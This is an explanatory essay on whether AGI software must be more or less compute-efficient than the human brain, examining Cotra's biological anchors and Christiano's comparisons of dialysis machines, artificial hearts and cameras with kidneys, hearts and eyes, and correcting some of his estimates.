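# How efficient AGI software must be compared with the human brain, and what gaps between nature and engineering suggest

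## What the question asks and how efficiency is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive start from the human brain, which already does that work. If the brain is a kind of computer, researchers can estimate how much calculation it performs each second. Computing power has become cheaper fairly steadily for decades, so a forecaster who knew how much of it an AGI needs could estimate when someone will be able to afford that much.

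An AGI may need more or less computation than a brain to do the same work, so the brain's figure alone does not settle how much it needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a reason for each possibility. Human designers can plan, while evolution had only blind chance, so their software might be more efficient than the brain. But many biological processes are still far beyond human technology, so the software might also be much less efficient. The size of the difference affects when AGI could arrive, because software that needs a thousand times the brain's computation has to wait for computers a thousand times as powerful.

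In 1988 the AI scientist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on an estimate that the brain performs about 10 trillion (10^13) calculations a second. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2008 computers reached the power he had projected, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had in effect assumed that anyone with as much computing power as a brain would also have software that used it as well as a brain does. He had also left out the much larger amount of computation that goes into producing such software.

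Ajeya Cotra tried to repair both omissions in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, her term for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report explicitly allows for software that is less efficient than the brain. Part of the evidence for that allowance came from Paul Christiano, a computer scientist and one of her technical advisors, who had compared several engineered devices with their counterparts in nature.

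### Units of computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, uses FLOP for a total number of operations and FLOP/s for the number performed each second. Writers can easily confuse the two because "FLOPs" can be read as either. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

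Estimates in this field are so rough that people state them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A device that is 3 OOM worse than another is a thousand times worse. Multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude, so separate losses of 2 OOM and 1 OOM make a combined loss of 3 OOM.

Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system uses while it works at human speed. Because computers often work faster than people, Cotra measures compute per "subjective second", the time a system takes to process as much material as a person processes in one second. A person reads three or four words a second. If a language model uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads three or four thousand words a second, it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain. A comparison that ignored its speed would make it look a thousand times less efficient than it is.

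Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system. Most modern AI systems learn by a kind of trial and error. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes a network that sees a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat" and adjusts its internal wiring a little after each one. Each attempt requires computation, so training takes far more than any single use of the system. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, runs on medium-sized computers, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that training it on them would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

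Running compute feeds into training compute. In Cotra's model the relation is a product:

training compute = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

The middle term is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a research programme. The last term grows with the size of the network, and bigger networks also use more FLOP per subjective second, so an inefficient design raises training compute in two ways. Cotra estimates that a tenfold rise in running compute raises training compute about a hundredfold.

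### Hardware efficiency and software efficiency

The claim that the brain is "more efficient" than a computer can refer to hardware or software. Hardware efficiency is the amount of computation a device performs per joule of energy. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule. Software efficiency is how well a system performs a task per FLOP, regardless of how much energy each FLOP uses.

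The energy a task takes depends on both software and hardware. It equals the FLOP the program needs for the task, divided by the FLOP the hardware delivers per joule. Suppose one program needs 10^15 FLOP for a task and runs on a chip that delivers 10^11 FLOP per joule. Another program needs 10^16 FLOP for the same task and runs on a chip that delivers 10^12 FLOP per joule. Both use 10,000 joules, so measuring only energy would miss that the second program needs ten times the computation.

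A forecast of AGI depends mainly on software efficiency, because the forecaster wants to know how many FLOP AGI takes. Hardware efficiency affects what each FLOP costs, and energy is only part of that cost. One commenter on the LessWrong post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argued that a machine with the abilities of a brain could draw 10,000 times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. The brain draws about 20 watts, so such a machine would draw about 200 kilowatts, which costs ten dollars an hour at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Even a power gap this large might therefore hardly delay AGI.

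Christiano used chess to estimate how much hardware and software had each contributed to progress since 1995, when a program called Fritz won the computer chess world championship. He compared Fritz with Stockfish 8, a much later program. In figures that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he concluded that modern algorithms on the old hardware would have won the 1995 title for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on compute, while modern hardware with the old algorithms would have won it for far less than a thousandth. The hardware figure measures money rather than energy. Christiano cautioned that software looks far more important if the goal is the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms barely improve past a certain point however much computing they get. Software efficiency therefore depends on the task and on how well the system has to do it.

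Training efficiency can be measured the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, describes how Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. They stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, and counted the FLOP used. The 2019 system needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. The choice of task matters here too. Later research found that the apparent speed of such progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

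Forecasters sometimes combine both kinds of progress into "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. A report from Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might take off gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Any statement about software efficiency therefore needs a date. The brain's FLOP/s stay the same, but the FLOP/s engineers would need to match it fall as their methods improve, so somebody who made the comparison in 1980 should have expected a much bigger shortfall than somebody who made it in 2020.

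### Required efficiency and expected efficiency

Given a brain and a computer, simple division tells how good the software has to be:

required efficiency = brain compute ÷ available compute

The required efficiency is the brain's FLOP/s divided by the machine's, which gives how many times more efficient than the brain the software must be to do the brain's work on that machine. Cotra used a central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, drawing on Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. If that figure is right, a machine with 10^14 FLOP/s can match the brain only if its software is ten times as efficient. For a machine with 10^17 FLOP/s, the required efficiency is one hundredth, so its software can be a hundred times less efficient than the brain and still match it.

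The division itself is sound, but any error in the estimate for the brain carries over to the result. If the true figure were 10^17 FLOP/s, software on the larger machine would have to be as efficient as the brain, whereas under the earlier estimate it could be 100 times less efficient.

Expected efficiency is the efficiency that software will actually have at a given date. No formula gives it, so forecasters have to infer it from evidence. Dividing brain compute by expected efficiency gives the compute that an AGI will need. Cotra's central guess for the methods of 2020 was one tenth of the brain's efficiency, which raises the compute needed from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Karnofsky says this factor of ten allows for the possibility that "digital brains" are less efficient than human ones, and that the true factor could be larger or smaller.

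A machine can run an AGI once expected efficiency is at least as high as required efficiency. Bigger computers lower the required efficiency and better software raises the expected efficiency, so the forecast is for the year when the two become equal. This has to happen for training as well as for running. Astral Codex Ten points to a Japanese supercomputer that could already do 10^17 FLOP/s. By Cotra's numbers, it was powerful enough to run ten AGIs at once, but no AGI existed because training a system of that size was far beyond any computer at the time.

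Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, doubts that the brain's computation is any guide to how much an AGI will need. He points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in different ways. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them on computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either turns computation into thought. Karnofsky answered that he would take power seriously as a measure if AI performance rose systematically with it, and if AI systems had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thinks computation is the better measure because it has properties of this sort.

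Yudkowsky's objection applies to expected efficiency, where it justifies a wide range of guesses more than a guess in any one direction. It doesn't affect required efficiency, which is only a ratio. Karnofsky read one of Yudkowsky's remarks as a prediction that AGI will use software "well over 100x as efficient as the human brain", and said he would not bet on it for the coming decades. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, such software would need less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Evidence could in principle narrow down the efficiency they disagree about.

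### Why kidneys and solar panels

Nobody had an AGI to compare with a brain in 2020, so Christiano looked at other problems that both evolution and engineers have solved, such as filtering blood, turning sunlight into usable energy, detecting light and moving limbs. For each problem, one can compare what the two solutions consume for the same result. If engineers usually fall short of nature by a similar factor, a forecaster has some reason to expect a similar factor for thinking. Christiano's rough estimate was that they usually fall short by a few orders of magnitude. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set out to study a similar collection of design problems. One of its questions is how much performance per unit of energy or mass engineers got from the first devices that matched nature. Those devices may be a better comparison for AGI, because the first AGI won't have had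 the decades of refinement that today's dialysis machines have had.

Applying the result to AI requires deciding what in a computer corresponds to the energy a kidney uses. Cotra likens the brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organ consumes while it works, and the total FLOP a brain performs between infancy and its most productive years to the energy it takes to build the organ. On this reading, the energy that devices use in operation is relevant to the compute needed to run an AI system, and the energy used to make them is relevant to the compute needed to train it.

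The first of these correspondences is difficult to apply because comparisons between organs and machines mostly measure energy, while the forecast depends on FLOP. Suppose an artificial brain would use a thousand times as much energy as a natural one for the same thinking, and its chips deliver a tenth as many FLOP per joule as the brain does. The chips then account for a factor of ten, and the software for the remaining factor of a hundred. A forecaster who attributed the whole factor of a thousand to the software would count the chips twice. Cotra's analogy avoids this problem by treating computation as the resource a mind consumes, as a kidney consumes energy. That choice may be sensible, but measurements of kidneys can't confirm it.

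## Christiano's table and how it was made

Christiano made his comparison in informal notes, with a short table at the top and rough calculations underneath. The table has nine rows covering seven kinds of device, because solar panels and computer chips each appear twice, on different measures. The devices include dialysis machines, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed; photodetectors, which register light, such as the sensor in a digital camera; and the V100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2017 and that many developers used to train AI models. Two rows give a payback period, which is how long a device must run to capture or store as much energy as it took to build.

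The fourth column below has the gaps from Christiano's table, and the last column has what his calculations come to.

| Engineered device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Gap in the table | Gap in the calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used in operation | 3 OOM worse | 2–3 OOM worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used in operation | 1–2 OOM worse | 1–2 OOM worse |
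| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1–2 OOM worse | 1–2 OOM worse |
| Photodetector | Eye | Overall performance for a given power | 3–4 OOM worse | About 3 OOM worse |
| Machines that move | Animals | Energy used in operation | 2 OOM worse | No calculation |
| Solar panel | Plant | Efficiency at converting sunlight | 1 OOM better | Slightly better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Payback period | 4 OOM worse | 4 OOM worse |
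| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Payback period | 2 OOM worse | About 3 OOM worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy needed to build it | 4 OOM worse | About 5 OOM worse |

Christiano concluded that engineered devices typically need 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same performance. He added that manufacturing costs differ by "a further 2-4 OOM". Taken literally, these figures mean a typical device costs 4 to 7 OOM more to build than its biological counterpart.

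Christiano called the gap "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent" compared with his initial estimates, but he didn't write those down, so readers can't tell how large or varied a gap he had expected. When Astral Codex Ten reprinted the table in 2022, Alexander was less impressed by its consistency and pointed out that the estimates span five orders of magnitude, from one better to four worse.

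### Turning money and tissue into energy

Christiano compared organs with machines by the energy they require, because neither money nor food could measure both a kidney and a dialysis machine. The comparison is fairly simple for devices in operation, since one can compare the watts that a machine and an organ use for the same work. It is much harder to compare the energy needed to build them.

Christiano mostly didn't try to add up the energy that goes into making a device. He took its price and worked out how much energy the same money would buy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. For example, he estimated that a dialysis machine costs about $15,000 and can serve 15 people, which comes to $1,000 per patient:

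$1,000 ÷ $0.05 per kWh = 20,000 kWh

He estimated the energy needed to grow an organ from the calories in its tissue, assuming that most of that energy goes into fats and proteins. Protein contains about 4 kilocalories per gram and fat about 9. Animal livers are about 30% protein and less than 5% fat, which gave him roughly 1.5 kilocalories per gram. A 150-gram kidney therefore contains 225 kilocalories, or about 0.2 kWh. The dialysis machine's 20,000 kWh is 100,000 times as much, a gap of 5 OOM.

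The price of energy makes little difference to this result. Christiano noted that oil, or electricity at the power station, costs closer to $0.03 per kWh. At that price $1,000 buys about 33,000 kWh, which widens the gap by only 0.2 OOM. Converting the machine's whole price into energy matters more, because energy is usually a minority of what a manufacturer spends. The rest goes on things like wages and research, and Christiano counted only energy for the body. He still thought this was probably the fairest comparison available, but warned that it might exaggerate nature's advantage by up to about 1 OOM.

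His figure for tissue probably exaggerates nature's advantage too, because growing an organ takes more energy than the organ contains. He estimated that making the fats and proteins adds perhaps 15 to 30%. As a check, he used the rule of thumb that predators recover about a tenth of the energy their prey has consumed. If that is right, growing an animal's tissue can't take much more than ten times the energy the tissue contains. He concluded that his figures were too low by at most half an order of magnitude on average across all organs, though a few organs that take unusually large amounts of energy to grow could be further off.

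If both errors are as large as he allowed, they total 1.5 OOM and reduce the kidney's advantage in build energy from 5 OOM to 3.5. Building the machine would still take about 3,000 times as much energy as building the organ.

Christiano compared total costs, including materials, because he thought this was the right way to judge a finished product such as a motor or a solar cell. For comparing manufacturing processes, he preferred to exclude the cost of raw materials for both the factory and the body and count only assembly. He expected this would add about 1 OOM to nature's advantage, since raw fats and proteins account for most of an organ's cost.

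One of Christiano's own checks cast doubt on his estimate of the energy needed to build a leaf. The estimate implied that a plant recovers the energy used to build it in about a minute, but the fastest-growing water plants take about half a day to double in size. This discrepancy of more than 2 OOM is larger than any bias he had allowed for, and he wrote that he didn't have much confidence in his estimates of manufacturing costs. Small arithmetic errors matter much less at this level of precision. He converted a $15 phone camera into 600 kWh when the right answer is 300, but the gap he reported, about 6 OOM, is the same either way.

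### Where the table and the calculations disagree

Several figures in the table don't match the calculations underneath it. For chemical energy storage, Christiano compared a plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas with a liver that turns sugar into fat. By his estimates, the gas plant has to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it, and the liver for about 12. The ratio is roughly 1,700, or 3 OOM, but the table lists 2. He thought the comparison was unfair to engineers because electricity is a more directly useful form of energy than sugar. He may have taken off a factor of ten for that reason, but he didn't say that he had.

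The table also lists a gap of 4 OOM for the energy needed to build V100 chips. Christiano calculated a gap of about 6 OOM, then lowered it to about 5 because he thought 6 was an overstatement. He didn't explain why the table lists 4 instead of 5.

The locomotion row has no calculation behind it. Christiano instead gives a list headed "Would like to look at", with a few facts about drones, insects, a robot arm and a human arm, and twice remarks that better measures exist. None of the facts is the energy that an animal or a machine uses to travel, which is what the row is supposed to compare. The figure of 2 OOM may still be a good guess, but it shouldn't count as a measurement that agrees with the other rows.

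Christiano's table lists solar panels as ten times as efficient as plants at converting sunlight, but in the text he called them only "a little bit more efficient". The table's figures for storage and chips are also more favourable to engineers than the text is.

The table also leaves out most of his estimates of the energy needed to build devices. It gives a figure only for chips, which are 4 OOM worse than nature. His notes also include estimates for dialysis machines (about 4 OOM worse), solar panels (about 6) and phone cameras (about 6). Near the end he described the typical ratio as about 6 OOM, a hundred times the figure in the table.

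Cotra's report summarises the comparison differently again, with engineered devices about 1 to 3 OOM worse on energy consumption and 3 to 5 OOM worse on manufacturing. Her energy range fits the rows for hearts and chips better than Christiano's own summary does, although it excludes the upper estimate for photodetectors. Her manufacturing range is centred on the table's figure for chips and falls below the 6 OOM that Christiano called typical.

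She used the manufacturing range for a hypothesis she called the Lifetime Anchor, under which training an AI takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. Because engineers do so much worse than nature at building things, she thought the true requirement under this hypothesis would be well above the brain's figure. She chose a factor of about 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", and also had other reasons for it, such as how much more data AI models need than people do. In its summary of her report, Epoch AI condensed the finding to a remark that the things people build are generally not very efficient compared with nature. It also noted that the Lifetime Anchor had only 5% of the weight in her forecast. A different range for manufacturing would therefore have changed her result very little through this hypothesis.

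Christiano's adjustments also make his claim of consistency harder to assess. In four cases he calculated a ratio and then reduced it by about 1 OOM: the cost of building a dialysis machine, the power used by computer chips, the cost of building those chips, and the performance of cameras. He had a reason each time. For instance, he thought that licensing and intellectual property made up much of a dialysis machine's price, and that the usual way of measuring the eye overstated its performance. But all four adjustments narrowed the gap, and he left other large gaps, such as the 6 OOM for building solar panels, unchanged. Some of the agreement between the rows may therefore come from his judgement about which results looked too large.

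### Which problems got into the table

Christiano didn't claim his examples were typical. He wanted a better idea of how often engineers fall short by more than three orders of magnitude, and a more serious attempt at a representative sample, though he admitted it was hard to say what "representative" would mean here.

Part of the difficulty, Christiano pointed out, is that for many organs a substitute 2 OOM less efficient than the original would be useless to a patient, so nobody invests in one. By his figures, a natural heart uses about 2.5 watts, so a replacement 2 OOM worse would use 250 watts, about three times as much as the entire human body. Dialysis machines can be this inefficient because they stand beside the patient, plug into the wall and run for only about ten hours a week. A list of working artificial organs will therefore contain few large gaps, even if large gaps are common.

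Other organs are missing because it is hard to say what a substitute would have to do. Researchers don't understand many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them, and Christiano worried that this might tend to be true of the hardest things biology does. If the intestines' job is to get usable energy out of biological material, he thought engineers could probably do relatively well, but a small intestine that works inside a human body seemed much harder to make. He found the reproductive system harder still and suggested treating it as a question about manufacturing.

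These omissions probably make the typical gap look smaller than it is. They are relevant to AGI because, when Christiano wrote, nobody could describe thinking well enough to copy it either. If thinking resembles the liver functions he had to leave out, the gap for AGI may be larger than those in his table. But an inefficient AGI could still be worth building, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a body.

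The table also leaves out problems on which engineers do better than nature. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 design problems, which the project published before it had any results. Christiano's table directly covers four of them: pumping blood, detecting light, extracting energy from sunlight and storing energy. His row on locomotion overlaps with a few more, such as running and swimming. But the list also includes travelling quickly and building tall structures. Aircraft are faster than any bird, and skyscrapers are taller than any tree. These cases don't directly contradict his conclusion, because speed and height aren't measures of efficiency. An aircraft can fly faster than a bird and still use more energy per kilogram carried. Publishing the list first makes it harder for researchers to drop a problem because its answer is inconvenient,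 although somebody still had to decide which 32 problems to include.

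## Kidneys, hearts and eyes against the machines that replace them

Christiano's figures for kidneys, hearts and eyes rest partly on guesses. Replacing several of these with measurements reduces the energy gap for keeping a kidney patient alive to about 1.5 OOM, and the newest artificial heart appears to use about as much energy as a natural one. The gap for eyes could be 2 to 5 OOM, depending on how one combines the different things an eye does well.

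### Kidneys and dialysis machines

Kidneys push water and small molecules out of the blood through a filter, take back nearly everything the body needs, and turn the rest into urine. A dialysis machine works more simply, by pumping the patient's blood along one side of a thin membrane while a salt solution flows along the other. Waste drifts through the membrane into the solution.

Christiano estimated that the machine uses 2 to 3 kilowatts while it runs, and that a patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week. Spread over the whole week, that is about 170 watts. He had no measurement for the kidneys, so he reasoned that the human body uses about 80 watts and that kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass, which suggested about 0.5 watts:

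170 watts ÷ 0.5 watts = 340, or about 2.5 OOM

This assumes that a gram of kidney uses as much energy as an average gram of the body, but it uses far more. *Metabolic Chaos in Kidney Disease*, a review of how kidneys obtain and use energy, attributes around 10% of the body's oxygen consumption to them. The body gets almost all its energy by burning food with oxygen, so the kidneys probably use about 10% of the 80 watts, or 8 watts. That is sixteen times Christiano's guess, and it reduces the gap from 2.5 OOM to 1.3.

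Measurements of the organ itself give similar results. *Role of Renal Oxygenation and Mitochondrial Function* reports that each kilogram of kidney uses 2.7 millimoles of oxygen a minute, more than any other major organ except the heart. Burning food releases about 450 joules per millimole of oxygen, so two kidneys of 150 grams each use about 6 watts. *Renal Metabolic Rate of Oxygen in Response to Hypoxia Challenges* reports about 2.1 millimoles per kilogram a minute in living people, measured with MRI, or about 5 watts. The reported spread is wide, equivalent to about 1.4 to 8 watts, but even 1.4 watts would put the gap at 2.1 OOM, still smaller than Christiano's.

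| Basis of the estimate | Kidneys' power | Gap to 170 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess from mass | 0.5 W | 2.5 OOM |
| MRI measurements of living people | 5 W | 1.5 OOM |
| Oxygen use per kilogram of kidney | 6 W | 1.4 OOM |
| Share of the body's oxygen use | 8 W | 1.3 OOM |

Kidneys use so much energy mainly to reabsorb what they filter. They filter about 180 litres of fluid a day and reabsorb 99.5% of the sodium in that fluid, according to *Renal Oxygen Demand and Nephron Function*. Another review, *Role of abnormal energy metabolism in the progression of chronic kidney disease*, estimates that this transport of dissolved substances takes at least half of the kidney's energy supply.

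A dialysis machine avoids this work because its solution already contains sodium at about the right concentration, so most of the patient's sodium stays in the blood. A typical machine instead uses about a third of its power to heat the solution. Warming about half a litre a minute from 15°C to body temperature takes nearly 800 watts. Engineers could recover some of the heat, but they have little reason to when the machine plugs into the wall. Part of the gap may be due more to cheap electricity than to any limit on what engineers can do.

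All these figures wrongly treat ten hours of dialysis a week as a full replacement for two kidneys. If a machine cleans 300 millilitres of blood a minute, a common rate, it cleans 180 litres in ten hours. Kidneys filter that much every day, so the machine does about a seventh of their work. Per litre cleaned, the gap widens by about 0.8 OOM, to between 2.1 and 2.4 OOM. Christiano's estimate of 2 to 3 OOM then looks about right, but only because he made two errors that roughly cancelled out, underestimating how much energy the kidneys use and overestimating how much of their work the machine does.

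The 1.5 OOM gap is the right one if the machine only has to keep someone alive, because healthy kidneys have so much spare capacity that people can donate one, and patients can survive on a fraction of normal filtering. The 2.3 OOM gap is closer if the machine has to equal a pair of healthy kidneys, though it still leaves out everything kidneys do besides filtering. They help regulate blood pressure and the production of red blood cells, and *Resting energy expenditure and kidney disease* adds that they release hormones and make glucose during starvation. Kidneys do all of this, including the filtering, on 5 to 8 watts, while the machine uses 170 watts just to filter.

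### Hearts and artificial hearts

The heart is easier to compare because its main job is mechanical. At rest it pumps about five litres of blood a minute, and one can check directly whether a machine pumps as much.

Christiano compared a 6-kilogram pump with a 0.3-kilogram natural heart. The pump is 20 times as heavy, though he allowed for a ratio of up to 50. He put the natural heart's power at about 2.5 watts and thought an artificial heart used "much less than 50 watts", or less than 20 times as much. From these figures he estimated a gap of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude in operation.

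His 6-kilogram pump matches the equipment for the SynCardia heart, which American regulators approved in 2004 for people waiting for a transplant. In *The Maglev Heart*, Timms describes a 6-kilogram case that the patient has to carry, with a loud air compressor inside. Tubes through the abdomen take the compressed air to two pumps in the chest. Surgeons have implanted more than 2,100 of these hearts, according to Picard Medical (2026), the manufacturer's parent company.

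Daniel Timms, a biomedical engineer, founded BiVACOR, whose artificial heart has a single moving part, a spinning disc that magnets suspend inside a titanium shell so that it never touches the sides. Vanes on one face of the disc push blood around the body, and vanes on the other face push it to the lungs. Surgeons in Texas first implanted one in a patient in July 2024, and he lived with it for eight days until he received a transplant. Four more American patients followed. A man in Sydney received one in November 2024 and became the first person in the world to leave hospital with the device when he went home the following February, according to Monash University's *Australia’s first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success*.

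The new heart needs about one watt for each litre per minute of blood it pumps, according to Bagley (2026), in *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*. Pumping five litres a minute would take about 5 watts, twice Christiano's figure for the natural heart, a gap of only 0.3 OOM. The article relies heavily on BiVACOR's chief medical officer, so the number isn't independent, but it is plausible. *One Thousand Dollar Assist Heart Pump for Patients from Developing Countries* describes a different pump, which supports only the left side of the heart and uses 9.6 watts to move nine litres a minute, also about one watt per litre per minute.

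Christiano's figure of 2.5 watts for the natural heart is probably too low. Moving five litres of blood a minute against normal blood pressure takes about 1.3 watts of mechanical power, so the heart would have to be more than 50% efficient, while Christiano's notes give about 20% for a human arm. *Role of Renal Oxygenation and Mitochondrial Function* gives the heart's oxygen use as 4.3 millimoles a minute per kilogram, which suggests about 10 watts for a 0.3-kilogram heart. By this measure, the BiVACOR heart uses half as much energy as the natural one.

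The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because it runs on electricity while the heart burns fuel directly. If a power station turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, supplying 5 watts takes 12.5 watts of fuel, slightly more than the natural heart uses. (The same correction would add 0.4 OOM to the kidney gap.) The controller and battery charging may add further losses. Even if these doubled the total, the machine would be only about 0.4 OOM less efficient than the heart, well below the 1 to 2 OOM in the table.

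The gap in mass has shrunk less. In 2019 Timms gave the weight of the pump as about 650 grams, roughly twice that of a natural heart. But the pump also needs a 4-kilogram external pack with a controller and two batteries, each lasting about five hours. The pump and pack together weigh about 15 times as much as a heart, a gap of 1.2 OOM. MedicalExpo's *Could Carmat’s Artificial Heart Be a Game Changer* lists similar figures for a competing French device, with about 4 kilograms of external equipment and four hours of battery life. Counting the batteries somewhat overstates the gap, because the heart's fuel comes from fat and sugar stored elsewhere in the body. BiVACOR has also been shrinking its controller, which Timms told MTPConnect (2026) had gone from the size of a large textbook to "about the size of a book".

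Nature still has a large advantage in building the pump. *One Thousand Dollar Assist Heart Pump* gives a price of $1,000, which buys 20,000 kilowatt-hours at Christiano's rate of $0.05 each. If heart tissue contains as much energy per gram as he estimated for liver, a natural heart contains about 0.5 kilowatt-hours. The machine's price therefore buys about 40,000 times the energy in a natural heart, a gap of 4.6 OOM, and the machine does only half of the heart's job.

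### What artificial hearts still can't do

Artificial hearts roughly match natural ones in energy efficiency, but doctors still use them mostly to keep patients alive until a donor heart becomes available. The main obstacle is durability. A natural heart beats about 112,000 times a day, and most last for decades without a replacement part.

SynCardia's device copies the beating motion with membranes and valves, which bend and wear. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes 47 patients who lived with one for more than a year. The device failed in 10% of them, and two died when a membrane ruptured. Picard Medical reported in March 2026 that one man had received a transplant after 1,636 days on a SynCardia heart, and that the longest anyone had lived with one was more than eight years.

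BiVACOR's disc should wear less because it touches nothing. BiVACOR's *A heart being developed to outlast the body* gives a design target of more than 20 years. The longest use that Bagley mentions is just over 100 days, so nobody yet knows whether the device can meet that target.

*Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* lists several problems besides wear. The pump and synthetic surfaces can damage blood, which can cause both clots and bleeding. Bacteria can enter the body along the cable or tubes that power the device. The natural heart also releases hormones and responds to nerves, and the body loses these signals when surgeons remove it. Two of BiVACOR's Australian patients died of bleeding in the brain several weeks after their operations. Independent reviewers concluded that the device was not to blame and pointed to the management of blood pressure and blood-thinning drugs, though a person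 with a healthy heart wouldn't normally need those drugs.

Energy efficiency affects some of these problems indirectly. A pump that needs only a few watts might be able to receive power through the skin without a cable, which would remove a common route for infection.

Artificial hearts have also become more efficient, which complicates forecasting from a single gap. The first one implanted in a human, in 1969, ran from a bedside console the size of a small appliance and kept the patient alive for 64 hours. Bagley describes BiVACOR's power needs as "dramatically lower" than those of earlier total artificial hearts. Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 OOM probably reflects those earlier devices, which may also be the closer parallel to a first AGI. The improvement came partly from no longer copying the natural heart. William Cohn, BiVACOR's chief medical officer, compared a beating artificial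 heart to an aeroplane with flapping wings. An efficient AI may likewise work quite differently from a brain. If so, early AIs that closely imitate the brain could be a poor guide to the efficiency of later ones.

### Eyes and cameras

A camera imitates an eye but doesn't replace one in a patient, so we can't use patient survival to judge whether it works well enough. We have to decide instead what counts as seeing as well as an eye.

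*Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye* (Skorka and Joseph, 2011) gives engineers a method for scoring cameras against the eye. It compares the two on power consumption, width of the visual field, spatial resolution (how fine a detail they can pick out), temporal resolution (how fast a change they can follow) and several measures of how well they distinguish light from noise. The values for the eye come from earlier experiments with human observers and cadavers. A camera's overall score is its gap from the eye on the measure where it does worst.

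Christiano picked the camera from their results that seemed most balanced, which used a 2003 Atmel sensor. It used about 1 OOM more power than the eye, had about 1 OOM lower temporal resolution and was about 2 OOM less precise. Precision was its largest shortfall, so the camera would score about 2 OOM below the eye under Skorka and Joseph's rule.

Christiano instead multiplied the gaps, or equivalently added their orders of magnitude, because he thought that most of the measures trade off in proportion to power. On that assumption, a camera that is ten times slower than the eye and uses ten times as much power would need a hundred times the eye's power to match its speed. The three figures for the Atmel sensor add up to 4 OOM, and Christiano put its total at 4 to 5. Most other cameras came out about 6 OOM below the eye.

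Multiplication is the better method for comparing efficiency, because it estimates how much power a camera would need to match the eye in every respect. Skorka and Joseph's rule is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix first. But multiplication only works if more power can produce each kind of improvement, and sometimes it can't. For example, more electricity won't produce a better picture if too little light reaches the sensor.

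Christiano also thought that multiplying the eye's measured values made it look better than it is, because they come from different conditions and the eye doesn't reach them all at once. The limit in dim light was the level at which the eye stops recognising colours, but it probably loses sharpness and speed before that. The sharpness was measured at the centre of the visual field, and most of the field is much blurrier. The speed came from tests with coarse patterns, and the eye may be slower with fine ones. To allow for this, he lowered the gap for the Atmel sensor to 3 or 4 OOM, and gave about 3 OOM as his best guess for photodetectors in general. He didn't calculate the size of each correction.

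Such a correction can greatly change estimates of the eye's resolution. *Cameras vs. the Human Eye*, a photography tutorial from Cambridge in Colour, calls the common comparison of the eye to a 52-megapixel camera misleading, because only the centre of a person's vision is that sharp. The figure comes from assuming that a person with normal vision can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across throughout a view 60 degrees wide and 60 degrees high. A camera needs about two pixels to record each detail, so it would need 7,200 pixels in each direction, or about 52 million altogether. If the sharp area is 5 degrees across, covering it takes only 360,000 pixels, plus a coarser image for the rest of the view.

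Christiano credited the eye with 100 million pixels, which put a 10-megapixel phone camera 1 OOM behind. Counting only what the eye sees sharply at a given moment puts the phone more than 1 OOM ahead. The higher count has some merit because people constantly move their eyes and can quickly bring any part of a scene into focus. But the choice of count changes the comparison by more than 2 OOM, about as much as the entire gap under Skorka and Joseph's rule.

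The cameras in Christiano's comparison also date from around 2003 to 2008, and he wrote that he didn't know how much sensors had improved since. Resolution has improved, as some phones now have 200-megapixel cameras, with twice as many pixels as even his generous figure for the eye. But dividing a sensor into more pixels makes each one smaller, so it catches less light. Many phones compensate by merging neighbouring pixels in the dark, which lowers resolution. Many also combine several exposures to widen their dynamic range, the span from the darkest to the brightest parts of a scene that a picture can hold, but this takes extra time and computation. A current phone may therefore match the eye on several measures separately but not on all of them at once, though if Christiano's corrections are right, the eye can't reach all its best values at once either. The gap today could well be smaller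 than the 3 OOM he estimated for the older cameras.

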